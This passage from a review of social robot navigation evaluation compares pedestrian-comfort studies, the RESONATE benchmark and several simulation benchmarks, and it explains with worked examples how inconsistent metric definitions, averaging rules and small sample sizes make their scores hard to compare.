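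A larger hallway experiment found a similar pattern. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot five times each and rate their comfort. Comfort rose sharply at a minimum distance of around 0.5 m and then levelled off. It was only moderately related to distance, about as strongly as to the robot's speed. It was most strongly related to a version of time to collision based on how fast the gap between robot and person was closing. The robot drove at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, much faster than the Jackal, so the half-metre threshold may not apply to slower robots.

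*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), by the same researchers, gives further evidence that smoothness matters. Participants were more comfortable with a robot under remote control than with either of two controllers based on social forces, and their ratings suggested that smoother movement was the reason. Reacting early may matter too. In *Look Further*, a robot that detected people from further away made a better impression than robots with other behaviours. That advantage disappeared in a residential building with limited visibility, where the robot has less chance to react early, as in the narrow turn.

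### Why people watching from above gave a different answer

*Metrics vs Surveys*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, found more support for distance measures. Trepella and colleagues compared eleven measures of the robot's movement with ratings from 70 people who watched animations. The average distance to the nearest person and the time spent in Hall's zones correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. Social work did not correlate strongly with any rating, and no measure captured smoothness well.

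The animations may have made distance seem more important because they showed the encounters from above, where gaps are easy to compare. In *Point of View* (2026), people rated identical robot movements differently depending on where they watched from, and the view of the person nearest the robot led to high discomfort.

*Metrics vs Surveys* also tested whether the measures could sort 24 runs into the same two groups as the ratings. With all eleven measures, the agreement was −0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The best subset scored 0.54, but the researchers had tried all 2,047 possible combinations. With so many combinations and only 24 runs, some would probably score well by luck, so the subset needs testing on new runs before it replaces a survey.

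### Similar participants and perfect tracking

The 30 participants in *RESONATE* were Italian volunteers with an average age of 27. About three-quarters were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. Older people, children and wheelchair users might care more about distance, especially if they can't step aside quickly. Each run included one to three people, and the 320 runs amount to 600 encounters, or about 20 per participant. Many of the ratings therefore come from people who had already got used to the robot.

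Although the robot was real, it also had privileged information. The motion-capture cameras supplied its position and everyone else's, and it used its laser scanner only to detect obstacles. Trepella and colleagues plan to add onboard detection.

### Why there are no learned policies

Trepella and colleagues planned to include policies trained by reinforcement learning but left them out for two reasons. Most of the policies trained with social costs generalised poorly to the real world and usually failed to reach the goal, although the paper gives no success rates. SARL, a popular crowd-navigation policy from 2019, was too slow. It made one decision every two seconds on the Jackal's computer, while the other controllers made 20 per second. At top speed, the robot would travel 1.2 m between SARL's decisions, compared with 3 cm for the others.

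The speed problem depends on the hardware. In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022), researchers connected their robot to a separate computer with a powerful graphics card, ran three learned policies among participants, and collected ratings of comfort and naturalness. SARL is also dated. *SNAP* (2026) reports a newer policy that outperformed two versions of SARL at every pedestrian speed and crowd size tested.

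Poor generalisation is harder to fix. The 2026 review *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* attributes it to noisy sensors, delays between command and movement, and people who stop, turn or ignore the robot in ways that simulators don't reproduce well. It recommends combining learned planners with conventional safety layers such as ORCA, DWA or an emergency stop.

Some recent policies do work outside simulation. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) describes one that was trained entirely in simulation and then drove a real robot through a busy corridor and a crowded lobby without further tuning. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes another that guided a robot to its goal at an exhibition venue while visitors crossed its path. But these demonstrations cover only a few runs, and the H2INT paper calls for broader quantitative field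 studies. Running such policies through *RESONATE*'s eight scenarios, on a robot with a faster computer, would show whether they can match SFM-MPPI.

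## How the benchmarks compare

The benchmarks differ in so many ways that their scores are rarely comparable. The table below lists the main differences.

*Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniNavBench, which tests whether a robot can carry out a chain of tasks, such as following a person, then finding a rubbish bin, then returning to the start. The robot should also stay at least 1.2 m from bystanders. The best of the four models tested completed 8.7% of episodes on one type of robot and at most 2% on the other two.

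| Benchmark | Robot's task | People | Do they react to the robot? | What the robot is told | What ends or fails a run | Social measures | Do people rate the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat 3.0 | Find and follow someone at home | One humanoid | No | The humanoid's position | Collision, or 1,500 steps | Following rate, collisions | No |
| Habitat 3.0c | Find and follow one resident among several | Several humanoids | Yes, except in 25% of episodes | Who each humanoid is, and their replies | Collision, or the step limit | Following rate, collisions with anyone and with the target | No |
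| Follow-Bench 2.0 | Follow someone through a crowd | Humanoids | Bystanders do, the target doesn't | A description or first picture of the target | Collision, or too far from the target | Time close to the target and to bystanders | No |
| Social-HM3D | Reach a goal indoors | Up to six humanoids | Yes, using ORCA | Direction and distance to the goal | Hitting a humanoid, or 500 steps | PSC, collisions | No |
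| SONG | Reach a goal in photorealistic scenes | Humanoids | No | Where the goal is | Touching a humanoid, five touches of objects, or 200 steps | PSC, closest distance, collisions | No |
| SocNavBench | Reach a goal through a crowd | Replayed recordings | No | Everyone's exact position | 60 seconds; a collision fails the run but doesn't end it | Distance, time to collision | No |
| PopNavShift | Reach a goal among different populations | Humanoids | Yes, in eight versions | Exact positions nearby | 45 seconds | Delay to pedestrians | No |
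| OmniNavBench | Carry out a chain of tasks | Humanoids on set routes | They avoid obstacles | Written instructions | Stopping in the wrong place, or falling over | Time within 1.2 m, following ratio | No |
| ABotN-PointBench | Reach a goal on permitted ground | None mentioned | – | The goal's coordinates | Three collision events outdoors, one indoors | None separate from success | No |
| SocialNav-SUB | Answer questions about a scene | People in recordings | – | Images with each person numbered | – | Agreement with participants | No |
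| Questionnaire protocol | Pass one person in a staged encounter | Participants | Yes, as instructed | – | The end of the encounter | Questionnaire | Yes |
| RESONATE | Reach a goal in eight staged encounters | Participants | Yes | Everyone's position | Collision, or 60 seconds | Distance, time in Hall's zones, social work | Yes |

Only the last two benchmarks ask people who met the robot what they thought of it.

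### What 85 papers measured

Most researchers choose their own measures and baselines instead of using a shared benchmark. Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) counted these choices in *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*. They searched the IEEE Xplore database for papers from January 2020 to July 2025 and kept the 85 that proposed a navigation method. Some of their totals disagree by a few papers, but this doesn't affect the overall picture.

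| What the paper did | Papers out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Reported non-social measures, such as success or travel time | 66 |
| Reported social measures | 46 |
| Reported both | 40 |
| Compared its method with someone else's, using measurements | 53 |
| Surveyed people who met the robot | 16 |
| Surveyed people and included someone else's method | 6 |

Nearly half of the social navigation papers use no social measure. The most common social measures were minimum distance, space compliance, a cost for entering personal space, and estimated collision risk. All four depend heavily on the robot's position relative to people, but in RESONATE, distance did not predict people's ratings of the robot well. The most common non-social measures were success, travel time, collisions and path length. Success weighted by path length (SPL) was used less often than Chhetri and colleagues had expected.

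The baselines were mostly old. Among the most common were ORCA, DWA, the social force model and the learned methods CADRL, SARL, LSTM-RL and CrowdNav. Of these, only CrowdNav dates from 2020 or later, so beating them is weak evidence that a method is better than its current rivals. The review does not count how many papers used each simulator.

Of 26 papers that claimed to outperform their baselines, 22 used at most two measures or compared against at most two rival methods. Three made claims that didn't follow from their evidence. About half of the papers that used any measures gave no reason for choosing them, so researchers may have picked the ones that suited their robot.

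Combining measures into one score doesn't solve this. Chhetri and colleagues found that every combined score they came across used arbitrary weights, and the weights in the RoboSense competition's formula are arbitrary too.

Their main recommendation is to name the exact algorithm and its settings, not just "ROS navigation stack", a widely used software package. This matters because plain DWA and plain MPPI performed differently in RESONATE even though both ran inside the same navigation software.

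### One name, several measures

Chhetri and colleagues counted two measures as the same if they differed only in threshold, or if one counted a problem and the other its absence. This is reasonable for counting what researchers care about, but it groups scores that aren't directly comparable.

Two papers from 2026 report a measure called SC (social or space compliance). Soualhi and colleagues define it as the share of time the robot spends too close to someone, so lower is better. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, by Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, defines it as the share of the trajectory in which the robot stays far enough away, so higher is better and a score of 10%, respectable in the first paper, would be very poor.

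| Source | Name of measure | Threshold | Measured between | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soualhi and colleagues | SC | 0.25 m and 0.45 m | Probably body edges | Lower |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | SC | 0.5 m | Probably body edges | Higher |
| *From Cognition to Precognition* | PSC | 1.0 m | Centres | Higher |
| Sun and colleagues | Social Intrusion Index | 1.2 m | Robot's centre and the person | Lower |
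| Trepella and colleagues | Share of time in each of Hall's zones | 0.45, 1.2 and 3.6 m | Body edges | Depends on the zone |

The two entries marked "probably" are inferred from results that would be hard to explain if distances were measured between centres. In Soualhi and colleagues' corridor, one robot's average closest distance in successful runs was 0.16 m, and at that distance between centres the bodies would overlap. Van Der Meer and colleagues' simulated humans have a radius of 0.3 m, and their robot spent about 10% of its trajectory within 0.5 m of someone without hitting anyone. If that distance were measured between centres, the robot's radius would have to be less than 0.2 m.

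The names of Hall's zones refer to different distances in different papers. Trepella and colleagues follow Hall in ending the intimate zone at 0.45 m, whereas Soualhi and colleagues end it at 0.25 m and use 0.45 m for the personal zone.

The definition matters, for example, if a robot drives in a straight line past a woman standing still. The robot moves 0.35 m per step, and at the closest point of its path its centre is 0.95 m from hers. Their bodies would touch if their centres were 0.55 m apart, so the gap between their bodies is always 0.55 m less than the distance between their centres.

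| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between centres (m) | 1.99 | 1.69 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| Gap between bodies (m) | 1.44 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

| Definition | Steps that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance: centres at least 1.0 m apart | All except step 6 | 90% |
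| Compliance: gap of at least 0.5 m | All except steps 5 to 7 | 70% |
| Intrusion: centres less than 1.2 m apart | Steps 4 to 8 | 50% |

The robot did the same thing in every row. If the 0.5 m threshold applied to the distance between centres instead of the gap, the robot would score 100%.

Other measures have the same problem:

- Following: a robot that stays 2.5 m behind someone gets full marks in OmniNavBench, which accepts 1 to 3 m, and none from Puig and colleagues, who accept 1 to 2 m.
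- Collision rate: most benchmarks report the share of episodes with a collision, but Francis and colleagues define it as the average number of collisions. If a robot hits people three times in one run and never in the other nine, its rate is 10% by one definition and 0.3 per run by the other.
- Responsibility: the original version from Wenzel and Probst leaves out the phase in which a conflict builds up, while the later version in *Responsibility and Engagement* includes it.
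- SII: this stands for Social Intrusion Index in OmniNavBench. In *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, it is the Social Individual Index, an older measure that rises smoothly as the robot approaches a person.

### Which runs enter the average

Two papers can define their measures identically and still rank robots' social behavior differently, because they average over different runs. Soualhi and colleagues include only successful runs, partly because other measures already penalize collisions and timeouts. Trepella and colleagues include every run in their social measures, because a robot affects the people around it whether or not it reaches its goal.

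Both arguments are reasonable, but the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose three robots each make the same ten runs, five in quiet rooms and five in crowded ones:

| Robot | PSC, successful runs only | PSC, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| A: succeeds every time, with an average PSC of 88% | 88% | 88% |
| B: succeeds in the quiet rooms with 92%, hits someone in the crowded ones with 70% | 92% | 81% |
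| C: succeeds in five runs with 84%, gets stuck away from people in the other five with 98% | 84% | 91% |

Counting only successful runs ranks robot B above robot A. Counting all runs reverses that order and moves robot C from last place to first. Neither method gives first place to the robot that always succeeds.

Averaging over only successful runs favours a robot that fails in crowded rooms, because those runs are left out of its score. Soualhi and colleagues saw signs of this in their results. Some robots with a limited field of view succeeded less often but had a larger minimum distance, probably because the runs they completed were less crowded.

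Averaging over all runs helps C, which gets credit for standing in an empty space. It can also hurt a robot that gets stuck next to someone. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' first test, the method with the best compliance (93.5%) timed out in 18.5% of runs, while DWA had the worst compliance (79.7%) and timed out in 32.1%.

Successful runs are sometimes too rare to base a social score on. In OmniNavBench, one model never completed an episode, so scoring only successful runs would leave it with no social score. Sun and colleagues instead average over all episodes with bystanders, but success rates are so low that the intrusion scores come almost entirely from failed runs. The lowest intrusion score, 2.7%, came from a robot that succeeded in about 1% of episodes.

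A fairer comparison uses only the runs that both robots completed. If robot A's PSC was 95% in the quiet rooms and 81% in the crowded ones, it beats robot B by 95% to 92% on the five runs they both finished. SocNavBench compares path, time and jerk this way, and PopNavShift reports such a comparison alongside its main results. This comparison leaves out the hardest runs, so it should be read alongside the success rates.

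Travel times also can't be compared directly, because the benchmarks treat failed runs differently. Trepella and colleagues average travel time over successful runs only, while Tan and colleagues count every failed run as 45 seconds, the time limit. A robot that arrives in 20 seconds in half its runs and fails in the rest would average 20 seconds under the first rule and 32.5 seconds under the second.

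### What to check before comparing two scores

**Privileged information.** Results listed under the same name may come from robots given different information. The main results table of *Robots Ask the Way* shows SDA's episode success falling from 0.43 with one resident to 0.16 with several. The 0.43 matches the version that Scofano and colleagues tested without privileged information, but the 0.16 comes from the version that receives the humanoids' true movements. That version scored 0.50 with one resident, so the like-for-like drop is larger, from 0.50 to 0.16.

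Giving every method the same information helps make a test fair but may not be enough. Van Der Meer and colleagues used one detection network to supply people's positions to every method that needed them. In their second test, the network sometimes missed humanoids who were standing still. SARL and CADRL had no other way to detect them and hit them in 20% and 36% of runs, respectively. The new method also used the laser scan directly, and its three versions hit none.

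**Thresholds.** To interpret a distance score, readers need to know the threshold, which points the distance is measured between, and whether a higher score is better. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to report the parameters of every measure that has them. If these details are missing, readers may be able to work them out from the sizes of the bodies, as above.

**Pedestrian model.** In Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests, the humanoids can see the robot and avoid it. Even DWA and MPPI, which treat people as ordinary obstacles, hit a moving humanoid in at most 0.1% of runs. Falcon hit one in 43% of runs in Social-HM3D. The sensors and buildings differ too, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is safer. PopNavShift found that changing the pedestrian population can reverse a ranking even within one simulator.

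The rule for ending a run can change a robot's personal space compliance (PSC), the share of steps in which it keeps enough distance from people. Suppose a robot gets too close to someone at step 18, stays too close, and hits them at step 20. If the run ends there, its PSC is 17/20, or 85%. If the run continues to step 100 and the robot doesn't get too close again, its PSC is 97%. For this reason, Francis and colleagues include the number of collisions that ends an episode in their list of parameters.

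The figure after a "±" or in brackets may describe variation between training runs rather than between sets of test episodes. Soualhi and colleagues trained each method three times and tested all three copies on the same 100 episodes. One method's success rate was 72%, with a spread of one percentage point between copies. That small spread shows that training gave consistent results, but not how much the success rate would change with a different set of episodes, where the standard error could be as high as 4.5 points.

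**Number of runs.** The standard error of a success rate p over n independent runs is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 runs and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a robot's success rate is five percentage points. The difference between two such robots has a standard error of about seven points, so it needs to be about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 runs each, a difference of about four points is enough. Testing both robots on the same episodes can reveal smaller differences, because neither gets an easier set. With five runs per robot and scenario, as in RESONATE, a single failure changes the success rate by 20 points.
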